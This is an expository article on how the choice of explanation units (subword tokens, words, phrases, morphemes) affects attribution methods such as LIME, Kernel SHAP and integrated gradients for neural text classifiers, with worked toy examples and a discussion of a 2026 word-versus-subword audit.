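# Choosing the Units of Explanation for Neural Text Classifiers: Tokens, Words, Phrases, Sentences and Tool-Derived Features

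## What an explanation of a text classifier is built from

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one category from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most text classifiers now are neural networks, which compute the category from millions or billions of learned numbers and output no reasons for it. Researchers have responded with methods that explain a single decision after it is made, usually by giving each part of the text a number, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed. The parts are the units of the explanation, and whoever uses such a method must choose them before computing any attributions. Units can range in size from fragments of words through phrases and sentences to whole passages, and their size is called the explanation's granularity. A unit can also be something other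 than a stretch of text, such as all the adjectives in a review or its average sentence length.

### From a text to a score

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes how a neural text classifier usually works. A tokenizer cuts the text into subword tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Each token has a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the network transforms these vectors layer by layer into one score per category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. This description applies to Transformers, the type of network behind BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many text classifiers build on. Some earlier neural classifiers had no subword step. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) uses a network that took one vector per whole word, slid filters along neighbouring words, kept each filter's strongest response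 and computed the class scores from those responses.

An explanation need not use the same pieces as the network. Suppose a classifier labels this review negative:

> The film is not bad, but the ending is unwatchable.

Here are five ways of dividing it up. The split of "unwatchable" in the top row is only one possibility, since tokenizers differ.

| Units | The review, divided | Number of units | A question the attributions bear on |
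|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | The · film · is · not · bad · , · but · the · ending · is · un · watch · able | 13 | Does "un" matter apart from "watch" and "able"? |
| Words | The · film · is · not · bad · but · the · ending · is · unwatchable | 10 | Does "bad" count against the film in spite of the "not"? |
| Phrases | The film · is not bad · but · the ending · is unwatchable | 5 | Does "is not bad" count for the film or against it? |
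| Clauses | The film is not bad · but the ending is unwatchable | 2 | Which half of the review decides the matter? |
| Adjectives | bad + unwatchable | 1 | How much depends on the adjectives together? |

An explanation in words might give "unwatchable" a large negative number, "bad" a smaller negative one and "not" a positive one. A reader could conclude that the classifier had mishandled the negation. An explanation in phrases gives "is not bad" a single number, possibly a positive one, and the reader would not suspect a problem with negation. An explanation in clauses gives a small positive number and a large negative one. An explanation based on adjectives gives one negative number, which doesn't show that "bad" is part of a mildly positive phrase. All of these could be correct accounts of the same decision by the same classifier.

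### Switching units on and off

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished the features a classifier computes with, which may mean nothing to a person, from an "interpretable representation" of the same input. For a text with $M$ units, this representation is a vector $z \in \{0,1\}^M$ in which $z_i = 1$ means that unit $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ that it is absent. The vector of all ones represents the original review. A map, $h_x$, turns any such vector back into a text that the classifier can score. The map is specific to the text $x$ because it has to keep a record of that text's words and their order. With words as units, setting the fourth entry to 0 gives "The film is bad, but the ending is unwatchable".

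The map also requires decisions about how to remove a word and how to treat repeated words. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that removal is easier in text than in images. Many text classifiers accept input of any length, so a word can be deleted, whereas an image model needs something to fill the gap. Zafar and colleagues nonetheless replaced each missing token with the tokenizer's "unknown" token. Ribeiro and colleagues used a bag of words, which has one switch for each distinct word. Ignoring capitals, the example then has eight units instead of ten, and switching off "is" removes it from both clauses.

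Sokol and Flach (2024) argue in a later version of their work, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, that the representation defines the question an explanation answers and limits which types of explanation can convey the answer. This is because a method that switches $M$ units on and off can produce only $2^M$ texts, and its only evidence about the classifier is the classifier's scores on those texts. Ten words give 1,024 texts. Two clauses give four: the whole review, each clause alone, and an empty text. None of the four contains "bad" without "not", so they can't show whether the classifier understood the negation or ignored both words. Two classifiers that give the same scores on these four texts will have identical clause explanations, however much their scores differ on other texts.

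Some model behaviour cannot be explained by which parts of the input are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no pattern of present and absent image patches can express. A text classifier that marked down reviews written entirely in capitals would pose the same difficulty, because the remaining words would still be in capitals after any word was removed.

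Sokol and Flach complain that researchers seldom consider this choice and mostly copy whatever an earlier tool did, which for text usually means splitting at the spaces. The formalism also allows a unit to be a word stem or a set of non-adjacent words, such as the adjectives in a text.

Explaining a classifier with the smallest available units tends to lose their joint effects. Thirteen subword switches can produce every text that two clause switches can, but an attribution method reports only 13 numbers, which summarize the thousands of scores it collected.

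### Three ways to compute attributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several popular methods produce explanations of the same additive form:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$ and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. To see what this form can and cannot hold, take just the two words "not bad" and some invented scores for the positive class:

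| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −0.1 |
| bad | −0.6 |
| not bad | +0.2 |

The two words' separate effects sum to −0.7, but their joint effect is +0.2. The difference of 0.9 is an interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. An additive formula has no term for interactions, so each method has to divide the 0.9 between the two words.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. It switches off random selections of units, has the classifier score the resulting texts, and looks for the $g$ that minimises

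$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the altered text moves away from the original; for text the distance $D$ is the cosine distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The penalty $\Omega$ caps the number of words in the explanation at some $K$. In plain terms this is a regression on mutilated copies of the review, in which the least mutilated copies count most.

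Suppose the weights in the toy example are 1 for "not bad", ½ for either word alone and ¼ for the empty text. The best fit then gives "not" +0.5 and "bad" 0, with a starting value of −0.4. These sum to 0.1, but the classifier's score was 0.2. With equal weights, the attributions become +0.35 and −0.15, and their sum with the new starting value is −0.025, which has the wrong sign. Sokol and Flach warn more generally that the coefficients of a linear model can be misleading when its inputs depend on one another. Neighbouring words nearly always depend on one another.

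Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Write $N$ for the set of all units and $v(S)$ for the score of the text in which only the units in $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in score when unit $i$ is added to the units already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those units are present when $i$ is added, if all units are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score from adding the unit. In the toy example, "not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by +0.8 if it is added after "bad", which averages to +0.35. "Bad" changes it by −0.6 if added first and by +0.3 if added after "not", which averages to −0.15. The two averages sum to 0.2,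 the total change from adding both words.

An exact calculation needs a score for all $2^M$ texts, which is out of the question for a long review in words. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted regression like LIME's recovers the same values if it drops the penalty and uses a particular weight:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

with $|z|$ the number of units present. This is the kernel in Kernel SHAP, which in practice samples a manageable number of texts. With ten words, a text that keeps one word or drops one has a weight of 0.1, while a text that keeps five has about 0.0014. LIME's weights favour texts close to the original; these favour both extremes, because a nearly empty text shows what a word does by itself and a nearly full one what it adds to the rest. For the empty and the complete text the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to pass exactly through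 both.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the model's output, an absent unit gets zero, and a unit's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much in every context. The theorem holds for a given map $h_x$, so it applies only after someone has chosen the units and decided what removing one means. It doesn't make those choices any less arbitrary, though people sometimes take it as a reason to stop worrying about them.

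Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, removes no words. It works on the embeddings. Let $x$ now stand for the full list of embedding coordinates of the text, and $x'$ for a baseline that represents the absence of any content. For text the three authors recommend all zeros. That corresponds to no actual text, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, so that zero is the natural limit of unimportance. The attribution of coordinate $i$ is

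$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method averages the slope of the score $F$ with respect to coordinate $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the text, then multiplies that average by the change in the coordinate. It uses the whole line because a score that climbs early and then levels off has a slope of zero at the text, so the slope there alone would give no credit to a coordinate that caused the entire climb. Adding up the results for all coordinates of a token's embedding gives one number for the token. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral.

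The choice of baseline can change the attributions a good deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the score $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½. From (1, 0), the second input gets everything, since it is the only one that changed. Neither answer is wrong, because each explains the change from a different baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same baseline. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

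Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to the model's score if the sum includes the score of the empty or baseline input. For integrated gradients, the numerical approximation must also be accurate enough, and the recommended way to test this is to check the total. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up to the model's score.

Because token attributions add up, an easy way to score a phrase or sentence is to sum the attributions of its tokens. This is the natural method for integrated gradients, since each embedding belongs to a token. For Shapley values, Zafar and colleagues distinguish this indirect method from a direct one, which switches whole sentences on and off without computing token values. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the score is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is ⅓, so a phrase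 containing two of them gets ⅔ by addition. If the phrase is treated as a single unit, it and the remaining word get ½ each. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five mathematical choices, including the baseline. All five take the list of features as given, but in this example changing only the list moves ⅙ of the total credit from the phrase to the remaining word.

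### Faithful, plausible, understood

People may mean different things when they call an explanation good. One is faithfulness, which is how well the attributions reflect what the classifier used. Two common measures test this by removing units from the text. Let $f$ be the score of the category that the classifier chose, and $r$ the units with the highest attributions for that category.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$
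$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

If $r$ contains what the classifier relied on, comprehensiveness should be large, because the score drops sharply without $r$, and sufficiency should be close to zero, because the score stays high with $r$ alone. With "unwatchable" as the top word, comprehensiveness compares the full review with "The film is not bad, but the ending is", and sufficiency compares it with the single word "unwatchable". Neither text looks much like the reviews a classifier trains on.

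Plausibility is agreement with the reasons people would give. Most readers would mark "unwatchable" as the reason for a negative label, and an explanation that does the same is plausible whether or not the classifier used the word. An implausible explanation can also be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier for separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, whose explanation featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. No person would give those words as reasons, so the explanation was useful in showing that the classifier should not be trusted.

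Simulatability tests a reader's understanding by measuring how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can predict the classifier's output with the explanation's help. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the basic experiment, forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. Zafar and colleagues contrast simulatability with annotation quality, which measures how often people reach the correct label. If the classifier mislabels a text, a participant who predicts the wrong label it gave succeeds at simulation but fails at annotation.

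Doshi-Velez and Kim were also early to describe the problem of units. They called the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and expected a person's experience with a task to affect which chunks that person has. A grammarian may well have a chunk for "the adjectives", while someone choosing a film is more likely to have one for "not bad". Lage, Chen and colleagues later used the term in controlled experiments with people, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

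## Subword tokens and whole words

The smallest units in common use are the tokens that the classifier reads. An explanation in tokens needs no outside tool, and gradient methods already give a result for every token. But a tokenizer chooses its pieces by counting strings of letters in a large body of text, and readers of the explanation have no reason to think in those pieces.

### How tokenizers split words

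Many tokenizers use one of two algorithms. The first, byte-pair encoding, starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, usually tens of thousands of entries. For example, if a training text contains "watch" five times, "able" four times and "catch" three times, the pairs a-t, t-c and c-h each occur eight times, so the first three joins produce "atch". The next join makes "watch", and three more make "able". If training stops there, "unwatchable" is split into u · n · watch · able. The prefix "un" remains two separate letters because it never appeared in the training text.

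WordPiece, BERT's tokenizer, builds its vocabulary in a similar way but favours pairs that occur together more often than the frequencies of their parts would predict. It puts "##" before every piece that continues a word. To split a new word, it takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits at the start, then the longest that fits what remains, and so on. The resulting split may not match how the word is built. If the vocabulary contains "un", "une", "##ease" and "##ase", for example, "unease" becomes une · ##ase rather than un · ##ease.

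Both algorithms keep common words whole and break up rare words, names and misspellings. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, notes that standard tokenizers favour frequent strings of letters over morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a simple measure of this splitting. At a fertility of 1, token and word explanations are the same, and the choice between them matters more as fertility rises.

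Arras and colleagues made their early word heat maps with a network that read whole words, so they could colour each word by a single number without combining scores for its pieces. Whole-word input requires a fixed vocabulary, and the model must drop any word outside it or treat all such words as the same unknown word. Subword tokenizers largely avoid this loss, but explanations of the models that use them initially score pieces of words.

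### From a vector to one number

Gradient methods produce a vector for each token, with one entry for each dimension of the token's embedding (768 in the base version of BERT). Scoring a word therefore requires a rule for reducing each vector to a single number and, if the word is split into several tokens, a way to combine their numbers.

Summing the entries, the natural rule for integrated gradients, keeps the total equal to the change in the score. Taking the mean divides every token's sum by 768. This preserves the signs and ranking, but the total no longer equals the change in the score. Another common choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never negative. Suppose one token has the entries +0.3 and −0.3, and another has +0.2 and +0.1. Their sums are 0 and 0.3, while their norms are about 0.42 and 0.22, so the two rules rank the tokens in opposite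 order.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the mean with the L2 norm. They used multilingual models of about BERT's size, trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They wanted to test faithfulness without removing parts of the input. They reasoned that a sentence and its translation are similar inputs, so a faithful method should give high attributions to words that translate each other. They aligned English sentences with their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French versions and correlated the attributions. For the method that multiplies each gradient by its input, the correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the norm. For integrated gradients, it was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the norm.

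In a separate test with BERT on English sentences, Zaman and Belinkov compared attributions with the words that people had highlighted as reasons. The norm again did better than the mean, with a mean average precision of 0.65 against 0.40 when the method was gradient times input, and 0.63 against 0.47 when it was integrated gradients. The sum would have done as badly as the mean in both tests, because they depend only on how the words are ranked, and the sum and the mean rank them identically.

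These results support the norm less strongly than they seem to. People who highlight words mark which ones matter, but not in which direction. A word with a strongly negative attribution comes last in a signed ranking but near the top of an unsigned one, so the comparison favours unsigned scores. Any stable property of a word can raise agreement between translations, so even a method that scored words by their length could do fairly well. On comprehensiveness, which depends on the classifier's output, the norm scored only slightly higher than gradient times input (0.31 against 0.29). Zaman and Belinkov attribute the narrow gaps on this measure to noise from the out-of-distribution texts that removal creates. The gaps may also be narrow because much of the norm's advantage on other measures has little to do with what the classifier used. The norm also cannot show whether a word counted for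 or against a label.

### Merging the pieces of a word

Suppose the tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three tokens, with attributions for the positive class of −0.6 for "un", +0.2 for "##watch" and −0.1 for "##able", and keeps "bad" as a single token with an attribution of −0.3. The four attributions add up to −0.8.

| Merging rule | unwatchable | bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
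| Mean | −0.17 | −0.3 | −0.47 |
| Maximum | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Largest in size, with its sign | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Only summing the attributions of a word's pieces preserves the total, so that the attributions still account for the score. But opposite signs cancel in a sum, so a word whose pieces have +0.5 and −0.5 gets zero, just like a word that the classifier ignored.

Taking the mean breaks the sum-to-score property and makes a word's value depend on how many pieces the tokenizer splits it into. Here "bad" ranks above "unwatchable" only because "unwatchable" has three pieces. If the same −0.5 had fallen on one token, the mean would also be −0.5. Even a piece with no effect, such as an apostrophe, moves the word's value closer to zero.

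Taking the maximum keeps only the most positive piece, which in this case makes a strongly negative word look mildly positive. Choosing the piece with the largest attribution in either direction avoids that mistake and shows the reader the strongest evidence inside the word. However, it still ignores any offsetting evidence from the other pieces, and a word with more pieces is more likely to contain an extreme value.

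The case for the mean is stronger when the token scores are norms or absolute values. These scores can't cancel, so the sum grows with every piece, and a word with four pieces of 0.2 each gets 0.8 and ranks above a single-token word with 0.5. Since rare words are split into more pieces, summed norms tend to favour them regardless of what the classifier did. Zaman and Belinkov's alignment step has a similar bias if the scores are norms. To match the English "8pm" with the German "20 Uhr", they add the scores of the two German words, which favours the longer expression. Summing signed attributions and averaging unsigned ones is a reasonable policy, as long as nobody presents the averages as shares of the score. Zaman and Belinkov's experiments do not test this policy, since they compared mean and norm over the dimensions of an embedding, not over the pieces of a word.

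BERT also adds tokens that belong to no word, such as a marker at the start of the text whose final vector is used for classification. These tokens receive attributions too. If a word-level display leaves them out, its attributions will not add up to the score, even when it sums the subword attributions within each word, so the display should report the remainder separately.

Converting labels from words to pieces also requires a rule. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict from BERT's attention weights which tokens annotators would mark as reasons for a label. The annotations were for whole words. If any piece of a word carried a mark, Mihaila labelled all its pieces as important. This rule treats "un", "##watch" and "##able" as equally important, and "unwatchable" counts as three training examples and "bad" as one.

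### Grouping before or after scoring

Perturbation methods can avoid merging by switching whole words on and off from the start. For Shapley values, this can give a different answer from summing the pieces, as in the earlier example of three words that count only together. Suppose the score changes by 1 only when the tokens "not", "un" and "##watchable" are all present. Each token gets ⅓, so the two pieces of "unwatchable" have a sum of ⅔ and a mean and maximum of ⅓. Treated as a single unit, the word gets ½, which no merging rule in the table gives.

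Both calculations use the same classifier. "Unwatchable" gets a higher summed value when the units are tokens because the last token added in any one order gets all the credit, and two of the three tokens belong to that word. If the tokenizer had split the word into four pieces and the score had required all of them, the word's summed value would have been ⅘.

A general rule follows from breaking the score down by sets of tokens. Let $a_T$ be the part of the score that appears only when every token in the set $T$ is present, beyond what the smaller sets inside $T$ contribute. The score of a text containing the tokens $S$ is then

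$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a_T$$

In the earlier "not bad" example, these parts were −0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and the interaction of 0.9 for the pair. The Shapley value divides each $a_T$ equally among the tokens in $T$. Let $k$ be the number of tokens in $T$ that are pieces of the word in question, and $n$ the number that come from elsewhere. If $k$ is at least 1, the word's share of $a_T$ is

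$$\frac{k}{k+n} \ \text{ if its pieces are summed}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+n} \ \text{ if the word is one unit}$$

and the difference between the two shares is

$$\frac{n(k-1)}{(k+n)(1+n)}$$

With $k = 2$ and $n = 1$, the difference is ⅔ − ½ = ⅙. It is zero when $n = 0$ or $k = 1$, so the two procedures agree whenever no interaction joins two or more pieces of the word to something outside it. Interactions among the pieces alone, or between a single piece and the rest of the text, do not affect this agreement. Negation violates the condition because "not" reverses the meaning of the complete word, which needs all its pieces.

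This calculation groups the tokens of one word and leaves the other tokens separate. If every word is a unit, $n$ in the second share is the number of other words instead of other tokens. The shares then also agree when each word with pieces in $T$ has the same number of them. For example, if two words have two pieces each and all four pieces are necessary, each word gets ½ whether the units are tokens or words.

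Integrated gradients avoids the disagreement because it moves all the embeddings from the baseline to the text along one straight line. The credit for moving a word's pieces as a block therefore equals the sum of the credits for moving each piece. If the score is the product of three inputs that run from 0 to 1, two belonging to "unwatchable" and one to "not", then "unwatchable" gets ⅔ whether it counts as two units or one. This consistency is convenient, but it doesn't make ⅔ the right answer, since the word still gets more credit than "not" because it has more pieces. For Shapley values, summing and grouping also give different results when tokens are merged into sentences.

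### Words against subwords in a 2026 audit

Arithmetic can show that the procedures differ, but not how much this matters for real classifiers. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, computed attributions for both subword tokens and whole words in a recent kind of model that takes a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass, without generating text. Delaunay audited five of these models, all adapted from Qwen3.5, a large language model with a byte-pair tokenizer. He compared the units on the smallest, which has 0.8 billion parameters, about seven times as many as BERT-base.

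The test used 100 inputs from two datasets, one of sentence pairs for natural language inference and one of synthetic notes about emergency patients, which Delaunay assembled from templates. The model answered a three-way question and a yes-or-no question about each input, making four settings. The attribution methods included LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out, which deletes one unit at a time and records the drop in probability. Kernel SHAP used at most 512 altered texts, enough to cover every combination of nine units but only a sample of the combinations in longer inputs.

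The remaining method, S1-SHAP, applies Kernel SHAP to the log-odds of the answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of its probability $p$, because probabilities change little near 0 and 1. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two alarming symptoms lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay acknowledges that Lundberg and Lee's original method already allowed for this transformation.

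Delaunay fixed the units before computing any attributions, so the audit tests words against subwords but provides no evidence on merging rules. These are the comprehensiveness scores for the three-way questions, averaged over removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of units:

| Method | Sentence pairs, words | Sentence pairs, subwords | Patient notes, words | Patient notes, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
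| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.433 | 0.443 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.453 | 0.469 |
| S1-SHAP | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.446 | 0.456 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.056 | 0.101 |

Excluding the random order, comprehensiveness scores for words and subwords differ by at most 0.020 in all four settings. Delaunay concludes that results stay within 0.03 and that working in words does not reduce faithfulness. Two sufficiency scores on the patient notes slightly exceed that margin. LIME's score rises from −0.022 in words to 0.015 in subwords on the three-way question, and leave-one-out's score rises from 0.013 to 0.049 on the yes-or-no question. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so both exceptions favour words.

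The random order also scores better in subwords, which complicates the comparison. A likely explanation is that deleting a tenth of the subwords at random damages more words than deleting a tenth of the words. After subtracting the random score, every method's lead over the random order is smaller in subwords than in words in all four settings, by 0.01 to 0.05. By this measure, words do slightly better than subwords.

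This evidence is still thin because it comes from a preprint that used 100 inputs and one small model. The inputs were also in English, where many words are single tokens, so the two lists of units must have overlapped heavily. The word-level results also show that the units depend on how "word" is defined. For a patient whose blood pressure was 68/40, leave-one-out listed "40" (+0.05) and "68" (+0.02) as separate features. Neither number means much without the other, so a doctor would presumably want them as one unit.

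Delaunay also compared deleting a word with replacing it with a mask placeholder. On the three-way sentence-pair task, the placeholder lowered comprehensiveness from 0.664 to 0.598 for S1-SHAP and from 0.658 to 0.584 for Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP's sufficiency also worsened, from 0.260 to 0.383. Delaunay attributes this to the placeholder being foreign to models of this type. The results for the random order support this explanation. Comprehensiveness there rose from 0.195 to 0.297, which suggests that placeholders disrupted predictions regardless of which words they replaced. BERT was pretrained on masked text, so the result may not carry over to classifiers built on it.

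Deleting a subword leaves the rest of the word behind, which can create a different word or a non-word. Deleting a whole word mostly avoids this problem. Removing "un" from "unwatchable" leaves "watchable", which has the opposite meaning, while removing "able" leaves "unwatch", which isn't a word. If the tokenizer then reprocesses the altered text, it may split the remainder differently, so a piece marked as present in the on/off vector may no longer exist as a token.

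Subwords remain useful for finding faults. A misspelled word usually breaks into different pieces from the correct one, and a single score for the whole word can't show which piece caused the error. Delaunay introduced typing errors into a fifth of the longer content words in the sentence pairs, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model changed 17 per cent of its answers to the three-way question. Three larger models changed between 5 and 8.3 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much the tokenizer contributed to these changes, but a developer who suspects the tokenizer has to examine the subwords.

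### The word as a default, and morphemes

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source explanation library that can compute attributions for tokens, words or sentences. It uses words by default because its developers consider subword and special tokens hard to interpret. In their comparison with Captum, Ferret, Inseq and SHAP, only Interpreto lets users set the granularity.

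Delaunay's results give that default some support, at least for English. The case would be stronger if the classifier also reassembled words internally, but that question concerns units taken from inside the classifier. A default can also make the choice of units easy to overlook. One example from Poché and colleagues explains a BERT classifier's prediction of joy for the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the display colours whole words. BERT's vocabulary is unlikely to contain the library's name, so the colour of that last word probably represents several tokens. Six of the library's ten attribution methods use gradients, which are computed for tokens. Anyone who publishes word-level results from such methods should state both the method and the merging rule.

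Words are a less satisfactory default in languages that pack more into each one. In Turkish, "evlerimizden" means "from our houses". Altinok divides it into ev · ##ler · ##imiz · ##den, which correspond to "house", the plural, "our" and "from". The word comes from an example sentence meaning "We left our houses and returned to Ankara", which has six units if the full stop counts as one. They become 13 tokens, a fertility of about 2.17. Seven of the 13 tokens continue a word, a rate of 0.54. (Altinok gives 0.38, having left two pieces of "Ankara'ya" out of the count.)

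A Turkish word can also contain its own negation. One entry in Altinok's test set is "gelmeyecekti", roughly "was not going to come", which consists of gel ("come"), me ("not"), yecek (future) and ti (past). A word-level explanation gives the whole word one number, which hides the negation just as a phrase-level explanation of "is not bad" does in English. Ordinary subwords might isolate "me" or split it, whereas morphemes would always isolate it.

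One way to explain a classifier in morphemes is to train it on them, so that the model and the explanation use the same units. This seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Altinok summarises a 2023 experiment in which Toraman and colleagues trained the same type of model with five tokenizers and tested it on six Turkish tasks. Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece did best overall, morphemes came slightly behind, and whole words did worse because of gaps in the vocabulary. Also in 2023, Erkaya and Güngör obtained small but consistent gains over WordPiece by keeping suffixes whole and letting the tokenizer learn the roots. In 2024, Kaya and Tantuğ tried tokens for grammatical tags, which made the texts longer and generally hurt performance under a limit of 512 tokens. None of the three comparisons tested how faithful or readable explanations in morphemes would be.

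For an existing classifier, a separate program can split words into morphemes, which the explanation method can then include or omit. In Turkish, omitting a morpheme can produce a misspelled word, because suffixes change form to fit their neighbours. For example, deleting the negative suffix "me" from "gelmeyecekti" leaves "gelyecekti", but the correct positive form is "gelecekti". Some of the resulting change in the classifier's output may therefore come from the misspelling rather than the missing negation.

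## Phrases from parsers and from the classifier's own interactions

Attributions for single words can be correct and still give a reader the wrong idea of how a classifier treats a phrase. Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores for the positive class, on a scale from −1 to +1:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| bad | −0.8 |
| not bad | +0.4 |

As in the earlier example, each word's Shapley value averages its effects over the two possible orders:

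$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac12\big[(-0.2 - 0) + (0.4 - (-0.8))\big] = +0.5$$
$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac12\big[(-0.8 - 0) + (0.4 - (-0.2))\big] = -0.1$$

The interaction is the joint score minus the two separate scores, plus the score of the empty text:

$$0.4 - (-0.2) - (-0.8) + 0 = 1.4$$

Each word's Shapley value is its separate score plus half this interaction. A reader who sees only the Shapley values, +0.5 and −0.1, could think "not" is favourable and "bad" is nearly neutral, although the classifier scores both words negatively on their own.

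A second classifier might score "not" at +0.5, "bad" at −0.1 and "not bad" at +0.4. It only adds the two word scores and has learned nothing about negation, yet its Shapley values are the same as the first classifier's. Treating the phrase as one unit doesn't distinguish the classifiers either, because both give "not bad" +0.4. The difference is visible only when the score each word gets on its own is shown with the score of the phrase. Explanations that score words, the phrases they form and so on up to the whole text are called hierarchical.

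A ten-word text contains 55 runs of adjacent words and can be divided into consecutive phrases in 512 ways. Some methods fix the phrases in advance, by length or by grammar, while others look for words that the classifier combines.

### N-grams and noun phrases

An n-gram is a run of *n* adjacent words. N-grams need no outside tool, but they overlap. The word "bad" belongs to "not bad", "is not bad" and several other n-grams, so a method needs a rule for dividing the credit among them.

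Convolutional classifiers provide such a rule. Each filter slides along the text and passes on only its strongest response, so it selects one n-gram. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, scored the selected n-grams. They traced each class score back to the filters with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's value among its inputs according to how much each contributed. An n-gram's contribution to a class is the sum of the contributions of the filters that selected it, and its relevance to the class is that sum minus its average contribution to the other classes. In "great pocket pc phone combination", "great" contributes slightly more to the positive class than "great pocket pc" does (0.082 against 0.079), but the longer n-gram ranks higher because it counts more heavily against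 the negative class.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze then reduced the list to the n-grams that decide the label. They call an n-gram positive if it favours the predicted class. A sufficient set is a group of positive n-grams that preserves the label when all other positive n-grams are switched off and the negative ones are kept. A necessary n-gram is a positive one whose removal changes the label. They switch off an n-gram by setting the output of every filter that selected it to zero, rather than deleting words, which could form new n-grams where the gap closes. To find a sufficient set, they start with all the positive n-grams and switch them off from weakest to strongest until the label changes. This is quick but doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

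Keeping the negative n-grams makes the definition stricter, because the positive evidence must then outweigh the evidence against the label. Without them, positive evidence would nearly always suffice for a positive label. For the question "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", which the classifier correctly labelled as asking for a number, "far is" and "how far is" formed a sufficient set. The method also exposed a fault in a sentiment classifier trained on only 2,250 sentences, which relied on "not" to label "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative. Removing "not" from a similar sentence changed the label to positive, with "very realistic" both sufficient and necessary.

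Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze compared their scores with LIME's on two sentences and found similar distributions. LIME gave a small score to the word "can", which no filter had selected. They count this against LIME, but deleting "can" joins its neighbours into n-grams that the original text did not contain, so LIME may have detected a real change in the score. They describe their n-grams as convincing to people but report no experiment with readers.

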